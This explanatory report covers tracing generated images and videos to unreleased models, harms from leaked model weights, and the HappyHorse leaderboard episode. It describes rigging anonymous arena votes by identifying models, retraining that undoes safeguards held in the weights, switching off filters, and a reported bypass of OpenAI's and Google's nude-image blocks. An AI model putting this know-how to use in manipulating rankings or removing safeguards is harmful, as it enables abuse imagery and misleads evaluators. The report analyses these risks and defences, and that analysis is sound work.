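The investigator then embeds the unknown picture as e* and chooses the model whose centroid is nearest:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\min_{M_i} \lVert e^* - c_i \rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The method needs no training, so it works on a prompt that no one has used before.

Someone interested in only one model can make references with that model alone. There is then no other centroid to compare, so the investigator sets a limit on how far from the centroid a picture may be:

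$$\lambda_\alpha = \text{quantile}_\alpha\big(\lVert x_i - c \rVert\big), \qquad \text{accept if } \lVert z - c \rVert \le \lambda_\alpha$$

Here x_i are the embeddings of the references, c is their centroid and z is the embedding of the unknown picture. If α is 0.8, the threshold λ (lambda) is the distance within which 80 percent of the references lie.

In a two-dimensional example, model A's four references are at (1,2), (2,1), (2,3) and (3,2), so its centroid is (2,2). Each reference is 1 away from the centroid, so A's threshold is 1 for any α. Model B's centroid is (6,6). An unknown picture at (3,3) is about 1.4 from A's centroid and 4.2 from B's, so the nearest-centroid method assigns the picture to A.

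If a third model, C, made the picture, that answer is wrong, and the method could not have given the right one because C was not on the list. A's threshold correctly rejects the picture, since 1.4 is more than 1, but this does not identify C as the source. If A had made the picture, the rejection would have been a mistake.

### How often it is right

In January 2026, Naseh and colleagues tested 22 models from eight companies, including GPT-Image-1, Midjourney v6 and several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. With each model, they made 30 pictures for each of 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis's arena, or 184,800 pictures in all. For comparison, they tried two older fingerprint methods. One averages the fine noise in a model's pictures, and the other measures how quickly fine detail fades. They also trained three classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, on 2,000 pictures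 from each model.

| Method | Right at first guess | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Fine-detail fingerprint | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| Noise fingerprint | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| Classifier using embeddings of pictures and prompts | 42.5% | 65.5% |
| Classifier using embeddings of pictures | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| Classifier using the pictures themselves | 54.9% | 72.9% |
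| Nearest centroid | 90.9% | 97.5% |

The centroid method had an advantage because it compared pictures made from the same prompt, while the classifiers had learned from other prompts. In *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of references matters. They compared pictures from ten generators with ten references from each, and correctly identified 67 percent of the pictures when the references showed any subject at all, but 85 percent when they showed the same broad subject, such as animals or vehicles. The centroid method's advantage is realistic, though, since anyone can send an arena's prompt to a public model.

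The method worked almost as well with ten references as with 30. Accuracy was about 85 percent with five references and 62 percent with one. The method can also distinguish closely related models. In the October 2025 study of 19 models by Naseh and colleagues, it confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3 percent of the time, and two versions of FLUX about 4 percent of the time.

When the researchers had references from all 22 models and asked only whether one particular model had made a picture, they were right 99.2 percent of the time. This question is easier than the one they answered with 91 percent accuracy, because if each model is equally likely, always answering "no" would be right 95.5 percent of the time.

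With references from the target model alone, accuracy fell to 92.6 percent, which is worse than always answering "no". With α at 0.8, the test missed 35 percent of the target's pictures and wrongly accepted 6 percent of other models' pictures. Other models made 21 pictures for every one of the target's, so only about a third of the "yes" answers were correct. Loosening the threshold by raising α to 0.95 missed fewer of the target's pictures but wrongly accepted 16 percent of the others.

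Individual models differ widely from these averages. The threshold for SDXL Turbo accepted almost no pictures from other models, while Qwen-Image's accepted 31 percent of them. A model with an unusual look is much easier to recognise in isolation than one whose pictures resemble those of other models.

### Which prompts give a model away?

Naseh and colleagues also scored each prompt by how well it separates the models. For every picture, they found the most similar other picture made from the same prompt. They counted a model as separable if, for a large enough share of its pictures, the most similar picture was by the same model. A prompt's score is the share of models that are separable. On 30 prompts with a perfect score, the centroid method correctly identified the model behind every picture. The choice of prompts partly guaranteed this result, because the models' clusters were already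 known not to overlap on them.

To find out what prompts that distinguish models have in common, researchers generated more than two million images with 11 models. Requests for a definite style, such as an oil painting or an anime portrait, separated the models well, while vague requests for a landscape, a city street or a logo did not.

This matters most on sites such as Arena, where visitors can choose the most revealing prompts. A visitor comparing a codenamed model with known ones would learn more by requesting a painting in a named artist's style than by requesting another city street.

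### Cheating in arenas

Naseh and colleagues mainly worried that people would use this method to rig votes. Text arenas have the same weakness. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that in August 2024, researchers told the Chatbot Arena team they could identify the models behind anonymous answers very accurately, partly from the words each model used. The two groups then simulated together how many votes an attacker would need. Naseh and colleagues cite other experiments showing that a few hundred well-placed votes could substantially improve a text model's rank.

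Cheating with images would be inexpensive for a large company. Generating one image from every commercial model in the study cost about $1.08, so five reference images from each cost about $5.40 per battle. If a site chose evenly among 22 models, a particular model would appear in one of every 11 battles, so each vote for it would cost about $59. Three hundred votes would cost roughly $18,000, or less if the site reused prompts.

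An unreleased model is harder for outsiders to identify because they cannot generate reference images with it. Its developer's staff can still recognise it in an anonymous test by comparing the test images with references from the secret model and from rivals' public APIs.

The researchers' main defence was to alter each picture slightly before anyone voted on it. Their software searched for small pixel changes that would move a picture's embedding away from its own cluster and towards a picture by another model. The smallest changes cut correct identification from 90 to 75 percent, and the largest cut it to 46 percent. The largest changes were also the easiest to see, which is a serious drawback on a site where people judge how pictures look.

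An attacker might try to undo the changes. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the altered pictures and by enlarging them with a diffusion model. Neither helped the attacker, whose accuracy fell from 75 percent to 69 percent with noise and 72 percent with enlargement. The researchers write that standard denoising can often reverse such defences, but their tests do not support that. A better attempt might still succeed.

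Arenas can also slow cheating by requiring logins, limiting how often people vote and looking for suspicious voting patterns. They could make models harder to recognise by using only prompts that reveal little about them, but voters would then have less to compare.

### When the right model is not on the list

People investigating a codename such as mona-lisa-1 know which pictures the model made and want to know which company built it. The most direct test would compare those pictures with images from each company's next model, but nobody outside the companies can generate those images. If observers used images from public models instead, the nearest-centroid method would always match the codenamed model to one of them, even if none was the right answer.

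Software could at least warn that an image comes from an unfamiliar model. Li and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their ten generators in turn. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that the software rates a random picture from the missing generator as less familiar than one from a known generator. The software scored between 66 and 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reports about 95 percent for one set of generators, using software trained specially for the task. The two results aren't directly comparable because the generators differ, but they suggest that the weak scores reflect the method as well as the difficulty of the problem.

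Using several pictures at once also helps. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, averaged the embeddings of eight pictures from the same source and compared the result with 12 known generators. In tests on 29 other models, this method had an AUROC of 89 percent, compared with 63 percent for a single picture. With a threshold designed to keep false alarms to 5 percent or less, it flagged 66 percent of the sets from unfamiliar models.

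At the rate Tosea reported, Arena's visitors could collect eight pictures from a codenamed model in about 80 battles. They would then have to compress and resize their reference pictures in the same way as Arena's. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold with unprocessed pictures, false alarms rose to 35 percent.

Software can also be trained to recognise one company's pictures. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, trained a classifier to separate pictures by OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from all others. Its AUROC was at least 98 percent against the three generators in its training set. Against generators outside that set, it was 93 percent for Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly and 86 percent for Stable Diffusion XL. Adding unlabelled pictures to the training raised that last figure to 90 percent, but they included pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable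 Diffusion XL, so those generators were no longer new to the classifier. A classifier trained to recognise DALL·E 3 might also fail to recognise OpenAI's next model.

### Family resemblance

An unreleased model may be a modified version of a public one, and its pictures sometimes reveal this. Chen and colleagues tested this on models whose origins were known, using embeddings from a program trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones rather than embeddings from CLIP. They traced 551 of 576 sets of pictures to the right original when the models had been lightly modified or merged, but only 1 of 360 when the models had been heavily retrained for a particular style, such as anime or photorealism.

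A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch. Tosea suspected that mona-lisa-1 was an adjusted version of an existing model. A match between its pictures and GPT Image 2's in this kind of test would have supported the theory, but a mismatch would not have ruled it out.

Small engineering changes can also hide a relationship. Chen and colleagues replaced the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns the model's internal numbers into pixels, with the one from version 2.1. Their software then attributed all 24 sets of pictures to version 2.1. When they made pictures with SDXL at half its usual width and height, the software no longer recognised any of them as SDXL's. A developer could easily make changes like these between versions without intending to disguise the model.

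CLIP is less suitable for tracing ancestry because it responds more to style. In one comparison using CLIP, an anime model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another based on SDXL were closer to each other than either was to its own base model. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 model was Anything v5, from the same series as the model that Hugging Face users had accused of containing NovelAI's weights. People who judge by eye can make the same mistake, since two models can draw the same kind of anime without sharing any weights.

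Images can give a rough idea of what went into a merged model. Chen and colleagues mixed Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a community model called DreamShaper in three proportions. Estimates from the images ranked the merges correctly but understated DreamShaper's share, giving 14, 29 and 47 percent instead of the true 25, 50 and 75 percent. A better estimate would still require the weights.

### Matching a model after launch

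These methods become more useful once a company releases a product, because anyone can then use it to make reference images. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that stores labelled images and gives a new image the label of its closest match. The operator can add a new generator by storing one or a few examples, without retraining the system. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) also aims to avoid the retraining that most earlier methods needed for every new model.

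Someone who saved pictures from OpenAI's Aurora models in October 2026 could use this approach to test whether those models became Images 2.6. They would send the original prompts to both versions of Images 2.6, both versions of Images 2.5 and some rival models, then compare the results with the saved pictures. If the red model's pictures were consistently much closer to those from the faster version of Images 2.6 than to any others, that would be far better evidence than a similar speed and a 17-day gap.

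A poor match would not prove that Aurora was a different model. OpenAI might have tuned it further after the test, or Arena and the API might handle prompts differently. The investigator would also need a distance threshold, because one centroid will always be nearest, even if it is a poor match.

The exact prompts are worth saving. Li and colleagues worked without them by having a language model describe each picture, then using the description as a new prompt. With ten references per generator, they matched 77.5 percent of the pictures to the correct generator, well below the 91 percent that Naseh and colleagues achieved with the original prompts. The two teams used different models and embeddings, so the missing prompts may explain only part of the gap.

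Observers can compare codenamed models with each other before launch. Chen and colleagues sorted pictures from 19 unfamiliar generators into groups, then assigned later sets from the same generators to the right group 76 percent of the time. Comparing images from mona-lisa-1 and luna-lisa-alpha this way would have been better evidence of a connection than the shared "lisa" in their names, though it would not have revealed who made them.

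### Video

Video provides an extra clue because models also differ in how their pictures change from frame to frame. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained to identify 19 video generators as well as real footage. The software was right 97 percent of the time when trained on the full set of labelled clips, and 95 percent when the final stage of training used only 0.5 percent of them.

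It did worse with Sora, at 73 and 60 percent. All the Sora results are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test may have included as few as 15 Sora clips, which makes the figures uncertain.

In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues trained the software on ten generators and then tested it on others. Several of the unfamiliar generators formed their own clusters. The researchers suggest that such software could infer whether an unknown model comes from a familiar team or builds on a familiar model. That would have been useful in May 2026, when people wondered whether Google's Omni was just Veo under a new name. But the suggestion is based on how the clusters look in a plot, and the researchers did not report how often such an inference would be right.

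Cheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution*, matched each video to the most similar one in a collection, without training on labelled clips. Their method uses tiny colour errors and how they change between frames. It identified the correct source, out of eight generators and real footage, 33 percent of the time with one reference clip per source, 68 percent with ten and 85 percent with 100. The generators were older, such as Pika and Stable Video Diffusion, so the results may not apply to current models.

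Clips that circulate before a launch are also likely to be in poor condition. Heavy compression reduced Cheng and colleagues' score from 85 to 71 percent, and cropping away half the frame reduced it to 68. Collecting enough good clips could take a long time. With Omni's early allowance of about two clips a day, a single account would have needed about 50 days to make 100.

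## What harm can an early leak do?

A leak can hurt people whose faces end up in abusive pictures, anyone who downloads a fake copy, and the company that made the model. But some of that harm would have happened anyway once the model came out. The Stable Diffusion leak probably added little harm, because Stability released the model openly about five days after the weights reached 4chan. A leak could add much more if the developer never meant to share the weights or had not finished the safeguards.

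### Deepfakes after the 2022 leak

In August 2022, 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion, according to the AI Incident Database. ActuIA, a French AI news site, also reports that 4chan users made nude images with the leaked model. Both accounts may be based on the same TechCrunch article. Nobody seems to have counted the images or the people in them.

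The abuse continued after the official release on 22 August. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an entry with an AI-written summary, reports that people shared fake celebrity nudes on Reddit, which banned several of the communities involved. In September, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to two White House officials about 4chan threads of Stable Diffusion pornography, some of it showing real people, and about pictures of violently beaten Asian women. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she blamed the official release and did not mention the leak. A deepfake posted on 25 August could have been made with the leaked or the released copy, so nobody can say exactly how much of the abuse the leak caused.

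The leak probably did only a small part of the harm, because the leaked researchers' version of Stable Diffusion was nearly the same as the public one. Stability AI labelled them "440k" and "470k", apparently after the number of training steps. The planned release had also already worried people. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from drawing public figures. Mostaque expected people to use the released model for explicit pictures. Eshoo quotes a message in which he told users who wanted to create offensive images to "make it on your own GPUs [graphics cards] when the model is released".

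If people had misused the model at a steady rate for two years after its release, starting five days early would have added 0.7 percent to the total. Misuse grew as the tools improved, so the first five days probably added even less. The figure would be higher if the leak also helped hobbyists finish their tools five days sooner, but five days is still short compared with the years that followed. The small increase does not lessen the harm to anyone depicted in a picture made during those five days.

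The official release also reached more people. Stability offered a demonstration page and a notebook for running the model, while 4chan users had to find a file and get it working. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that even small obstacles prevent much abuse, because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. It cites digital piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Piracy is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a file on a message board does less harm per day than an easy official download.

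### What the open release led to

At first, people mostly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of celebrities, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach the model a new face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online could become a target.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to draw particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the about 2,000 versions the researchers examined closely, 96 percent targeted women. Some targets had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone could make such a version with as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes on a powerful home graphics card. The versions examined closely were based on Stable Diffusion and Flux,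 which their developers had released openly.

Most of the 35,000 were on Civitai, which has since promised to remove them all, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. But after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to take them down.

The developer's choice of training pictures seems to matter much more than whether a model leaks a few days early. Stability trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that included pornography, then filtered it out for version 2.0. Fortune (2022) attributed version 2.0's difficulty with explicit pictures to this filtering. Stability appears to have later trained SDXL on sexual content again, though it has not published details. Kamachee and colleagues counted what Civitai's users had made with each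 generation of the model.

| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others | Results for three explicit search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | At least 300,000 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1.x, but filtering did not directly cause all of that difference. The ratios imply that version 2.x also had about 80 times fewer models of other kinds, because hobbyists largely ignored it. The ratio of sexual models to others was therefore about two and a half times lower than in version 1.x. Filtering may also have made version 2.x less popular. One Reddit user said people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual pictures. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in hobbyists'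 tastes may also have contributed.

People can keep using an old model after a safer version is released. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out that app makers can strip out the protections Stability added in July 2023 or use an earlier model. This is equally true whether a model was leaked or openly released.

NovelAI's leak is harder to judge, because the company had no plan to release the weights. But anyone who wanted explicit pictures could already download Stable Diffusion and retrain it. The leak gave them better drawings, mostly anime-style, rather than an entirely new ability. There is little evidence about how much abusive material people made with the leaked model.

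A stolen copy of a leading hosted video model could do more damage. Its effect should be measured against the best video model people could already download, and it would add to the abuse until an equally good open model came out. Open models already cause harm. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62 percent of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and a site that archives its content, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that the number of realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it found rose by 26,362 percent between 2024 and 2025. A stolen model would make this worse if it were more realistic, easier to use or better at copying a particular person.

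### Which safeguards disappear?

Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, so a leaked copy includes them. Others are separate programs that usually run on the developer's servers, and these are usually missing after a leak.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a weight leak | During an access leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual pictures from the training data | In the weights | Remains, but retraining can undo it | Remains |
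| Training the model to forget sexual content | In the weights | Remains if the developer had already done it, but retraining can undo it | May be unfinished |
| Filters that check prompts and finished images | In separate software | Gone or easy to switch off | Work if the developer has turned them on, but may be unfinished |
| Account checks and bans | On the developer's servers | Gone | Apply to the tester whose access people are sharing |
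| Watermarks and signed records | Usually in separate software | Usually gone | Usually remain |

Developers normally filter the training data before they start training, so even an early checkpoint benefits from the filtering. They may add other safeguards only near the end, so a leaked early checkpoint could lack safeguards that the final weights would have had.

None of the safeguards in the weights is permanent. Somebody can retrain a model on the kind of picture its developer removed from the training data, although this takes more skill and effort than switching off a filter. A little retraining can often easily undo methods that remove a finished model's ability to make sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. Filtering the training data can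 also be too weak to help. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content, but gave no details, and people still used the model widely to make sexual videos.

The Stable Diffusion leak removed almost no protection, because users of the official release could also switch off its safety classifier and ignore its licence. Leaking a hosted model's weights would remove more, because people could run the model without prompt filters or account bans, and the company could not cut off their access.

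In an access leak, such as the Sora protest, the model still runs on the developer's servers and under the developer's control. But everyone on the artists' page shared the testers' access, so OpenAI could not have banned one abusive visitor without shutting out the rest. Red teamers were also still testing Sora, so its safeguards may have been weaker than they were at launch. There is no known case of abuse on the page.

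Finished safeguards can fail too. In October 2026, researchers got around the filters on image models from OpenAI and Google and produced nude images, as Kern reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) ("Researchers crack OpenAI's and Google's nude-image blocks"). Newer models were reportedly more vulnerable. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), summarising an Ars Technica report, adds that the technique worked fairly consistently and that neither company had explained how it would respond. The harm from an access leak should therefore be compared with that from a launched product, which many more people can use and whose filters sometimes fail.

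A company can also choose weak safeguards, as xAI did when it deliberately let its hosted model Grok Imagine make sexual videos. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. At its peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite. By comparison, the artists' Sora page produced 217 videos of all kinds in about three hours. The harm from Grok happened without a leak, but xAI could still tighten its rules for every user, which would have been impossible if people were running the model on their own computers.

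### Risks to people looking for a leak

People who want an unreleased model are easy to deceive. They expect the file to come from a stranger, they are in a hurry, and the developer has not yet published an official copy or checksum to compare it with. Criminals can exploit this by putting a famous model's name on a harmful file. Civitai warned of malicious files disguised as SDXL 0.9 when the weights leaked in July 2023, but there is no good count of the victims.

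Even a file that contains a working model can be dangerous. Stable Diffusion's first public weights came as .ckpt files, which use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved data, and these instructions can also run other code. An attacker can add code that installs malware or copies passwords, and it may run as soon as the user loads the model. If the weights are genuine, the model will still generate images normally, so the victim may not notice anything wrong.

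The safetensors format, developed by Hugging Face, removes this danger by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a short list giving the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program reads the list and copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Recent versions of PyTorch, the software that most image models use, also block most pickle instructions by default, but people often run old versions.

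Converting a suspicious .ckpt file to safetensors may not help, because an ordinary converter has to load the original pickle file first and may run any code hidden in it. Getting a safetensors copy from the developer is safer. Safetensors cannot protect someone who downloads a fake installer along with the weights, and it does not show who made the model or whether it is the one the user wanted.

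Harmful code can also hide in the tools around a model. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes an add-on that connected ComfyUI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, to language models and appeared to steal users' login details. A group called NullBulge claimed responsibility and said it opposed AI art. The add-on had nothing to do with a leak, so the case shows that attackers target people who make AI images, but not that leaks attract more attacks. Using safetensors would not have protected these users, because the harmful code was in the add-on.

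The extra risk from a leak should fall once the developer publishes a genuine copy, as Stability did with SDXL 0.9, because most people then have no reason to use a torrent. NovelAI never offered its users an official download, so anyone who wanted a copy of the model had to keep trusting the strangers who shared it.

A hosted model should have no file to download. Anyone offering "Sora weights" after the artists' protest was almost certainly offering something else, since the artists never had the weights. Whoever runs a page that shares access to a model may also be able to keep the prompts and photographs that visitors send. There is no evidence that the Sora protesters did this.

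### What the developer loses

Anlatan has the strongest case for having lost trade secrets, because the thief took its code as well as NovelAI's weights. Competitors could study the company's improvements without paying for the experiments behind them, and subscribers could run the model at home for free. The financial loss is unclear, because Anlatan had planned to publish its improvements anyway and there are no public figures on how many customers it lost.

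Stability had much less to lose from the Stable Diffusion leak, because it was about to give the model away. It still announced $101 million in funding that October. OpenAI's competitors learned only what they could see in the Sora clips and on the artists' page.

The evidence that leaks make companies release models sooner is weak. On 18 August 2022, ETCentric expected a public release of Stable Diffusion "in the coming weeks", but it came four days later. The leak might have persuaded Stability to hurry, but Stability had already promised a release "soon" when it gave researchers the weights, and ETCentric may have been repeating an older estimate. There is no good evidence that the later leaks changed the launch dates of SDXL 1.0 or Sora.

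A rushed launch could hurt the public as well as the company. Kamachee and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use them and fix problems before publishing the weights. A developer that hurries because of a leak has less time for this. One that has already lost the weights may see less point in delaying, even if an official download would reach many people who would never look for a leaked copy.

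Leaks can also damage trust between companies and testers. After the Sora leak, artists who had no part in it lost their access, and some were angry. A company that fears another leak might invite fewer testers or show them less, and so miss problems that testers would have found. Nobody has measured whether leaks make companies test less, and the evidence from Sora is limited to individual complaints. Stability kept sharing weights with researchers after the 2022 leak, and OpenAI still let outsiders test Sora 2.

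### Can a leak do good?

Companies reveal little about how they prevent abuse, so a leak could give the public information it needs. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models and found no mention of testing whether people could retrain the models to make sexual content. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, which said the makers of CogVideoX had filtered and tested their model but did not explain how.

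A weight leak would let independent researchers run tests that a hosted service does not allow, such as retraining the model to see how quickly its safeguards fail. But anyone who wanted to abuse the model would get the same file, and the developer could not take it back. Even with the weights, researchers might be unable to answer other questions. All ten video models were already available to download, yet outsiders could not find out how the developers had filtered the training data.

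Supporters of open models have a stronger case than supporters of leaks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticised Eshoo's call to restrict models such as Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues, who are much more worried about abuse, agree that open weights help researchers study safety and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. These benefits depend largely on people being able to use and improve the models openly. NovelAI's leaked weights gave hobbyists a better model, but anyone who built a product or a research project on them took a legal risk.

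The Sora access leak is easier to justify because it drew attention to the artists' complaints about unpaid work and control over their videos, and OpenAI could end it within hours. But visitors learned little about Sora's quality in that time, and the artists could have published their letter without sharing access to the model. Sharing access mainly brought publicity, and some of the harm fell on testers who had not agreed to the protest.

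A leak of information about a model can inform people without giving them the model to misuse. Most such leaks about image and video models have revealed only product news, such as a name or a likely launch date, which people would have learned within weeks. An internal document showing that a company had ignored a serious safety problem would be far more valuable to the public, but none of the main cases has involved one.

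## What do leaks and anonymous tests show about competition?

Early sightings of an unreleased model can give rivals, investors and customers their first evidence that a company has caught up or pulled ahead. That evidence is useful only if people know who made the model and how well the test measured it. Both were in doubt in April 2026, when a video model called HappyHorse topped a major ranking before outsiders knew who had made it.

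### HappyHorse

HappyHorse-1.0 appeared on Artificial Analysis's video leaderboard around 7 April, according to Invezz's *What is the HappyHorse AI model everyone is talking about?* (2026). It came with no announcement or technical paper, and the leaderboard listed its maker only as "HappyHorse". The model topped the rankings for videos made from text and from pictures, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

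Alibaba confirmed on 10 April that HappyHorse was its model. TechNode's *Alibaba confirms HappyHorse belongs to its ATH unit* (2026) explains that the model came from the innovation unit of Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group formed the month before. The company said the model was still in testing and promised API access soon. Alibaba did not object to the model's presence on the leaderboard, so this was almost certainly an anonymous test and not a leak.

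In the three days before that, people had guessed several other makers. The table draws on Wallstreetcn's *Mysterious "Happy Horse" Dominates Leaderboard, Crushing Seedance 2.0* (8 April 2026).

| Guess | Main clue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Its founder's surname, Ma, means "horse" | Wrong |
| Alibaba | Its founder has the same surname | Right |
| Xiaomi | Its founder is said to like surprises | Wrong |
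| DeepSeek | It had once quietly launched and removed another model | Wrong |
| Sand.ai, a Beijing start-up | Published figures matched those of its open model | Apparently wrong |
| A lab in Alibaba's shopping business, led by Zhang Di | Zhang had run the Kling video model at a rival, Kuaishou | Right company, apparently the wrong unit |

The Sand.ai theory had the most detailed evidence. An X user compared HappyHorse's published test results with those of daVinci-MagiHuman, a model that Sand.ai and a Shanghai research lab had released openly on 23 March. The scores for visual quality, physical consistency and faithfulness to the prompt matched, as did the technical design, list of languages and website layout.

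But the details about HappyHorse came from websites that Alibaba later disowned. Its new X account said, "No official website yet — anything you've seen out there isn't us," in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Alibaba's Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* (2026). Somebody may have copied daVinci-MagiHuman's figures onto a page about HappyHorse, which would explain the close match. Other people had correctly inferred that the maker was Chinese because a site listed Mandarin and Cantonese before English, but that clue was no more reliable.

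*Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a blog post from 8 April, had warned that nobody had verified the technical claims on the websites, although anyone could check the leaderboard result. The sites' links to code and weights led only to "coming soon" pages.

The wrong attribution also led to a wrong conclusion about the industry. Wallstreetcn argued that, whoever owned HappyHorse, a product based on an open model had matched the best closed models for the first time, threatening the prices closed developers could charge. That argument depended on the Sand.ai theory, but Alibaba's statement gave no sign that it had built HappyHorse on an open model.

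People with inside knowledge provided better evidence. OODA Loop's *Alibaba Anonymously Launches New AI Video Model* summarises a news report that cited two people who knew of Alibaba's involvement and named the company before it named itself. This was an information leak if they spoke without permission, but Alibaba could have authorised them. Later, Wallstreetcn's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* (2026) cited informed sources who said Zheng Bo led the team. Zhang Di may still have worked on the model.

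### How large was the lead?

Scores in an arena change as votes come in, so reports from the same week give slightly different numbers. On 8 April, according to *Happy Horse 1.0*, HappyHorse had 1,355 points for silent videos made from text, and Seedance 2.0 had 1,273. These are Elo points, a scale that began in chess. Artificial Analysis calculates them with the Bradley–Terry model and then changes the units, so that a difference of 1 in strength becomes about 174 points. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

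$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Here the difference is 82 points. Dividing −82 by 400 gives −0.205, and 10 to that power is about 0.62. The chance is therefore 1 ÷ 1.62, or 62 percent. HappyHorse would win about 62 of every 100 comparisons with Seedance and lose the other 38.

The lead was too large to be due to chance. HappyHorse's score came from 5,062 comparisons, with a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points, and Seedance's came from 8,130, with a margin of plus or minus 8. Even if both scores were off by the full margin, HappyHorse would win between 59 and 64 percent of comparisons. Artificial Analysis notes that its margins may be slightly too narrow because it treats every vote as independent, even when several come from the same person or concern the same prompt.

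A clear lead in one test can depend on what the test contains. Wallstreetcn reported an unverified complaint that portraits and talking people made up more than 60 percent of the samples, which would favour a model that is good at faces. If HappyHorse won 70 percent of the comparisons on these samples and half of the rest, it would win 62 percent overall when they made up 60 percent of the test, which is the win rate its actual lead implies. If they made up 30 percent, it would win 56 percent. The same two models could therefore be far apart in one arena and close in another.

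HappyHorse also had no lead when the videos included sound. Wallstreetcn put it slightly behind Seedance on 8 April, and a later, undated copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shows them tied at 1,211 points. That leaderboard listed no API for Seedance and marked HappyHorse's as "coming soon". The next three models were more than 110 points behind but were already available through APIs for $16.80 to $24 per minute of video. A business that needed video immediately therefore had to choose a lower-ranked model.

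HappyHorse beat Alibaba's own earlier video models as well as its rivals' models. The earlier models, sold under the Wan name, ranked some 20 places lower, according to The Star's *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Alibaba had released a new version of Wan earlier that month and had not previously said that several of its teams were building video tools in parallel. It released HappyHorse 1.1 on 22 June, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1* ("Alibaba releases video generation model HappyHorse 1.1").

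### Did the rumour move Alibaba's shares?

Alibaba's shares rose as much as 8 percent on Wednesday 8 April, while its link to HappyHorse was still a rumour. The Star attributes the rise to people who had made the connection. Invezz reports that the shares gained 6.75 percent that week before Friday, and also mentions other causes.

Most of the rise probably had nothing to do with HappyHorse. The United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and shares jumped across Asia, as Zhang Shidong's *Stocks rise and oil slumps on US-Iran truce* reports. The Hong Kong exchange was also reopening after three days of holidays, so Wednesday's prices reflected several days of news. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose 5.22 percent that day, according to China Daily's *HK stocks advance on return from break, tech index surges 5.22%* (2026).

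If Alibaba gained 6.75 percent on Wednesday, it beat the technology index by about 1.5 percentage points. Even that small difference has other possible explanations. Alibaba announced a new technology committee and promoted its main AI lab to a separate business unit on the same day. Its shares may also routinely move more than the market. If they usually moved 1.3 times as much as the index, the general rally would account for the whole gain.

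Minute-by-minute prices would be more informative. If Alibaba's shares jumped just after a widely read post named the company, without a similar jump in other technology shares, that would suggest the rumour mattered. Alibaba's shares closed 2.12 percent higher on Friday, when the company confirmed the rumour, but many investors had already guessed by then.

### Nano Banana and OpenAI's response

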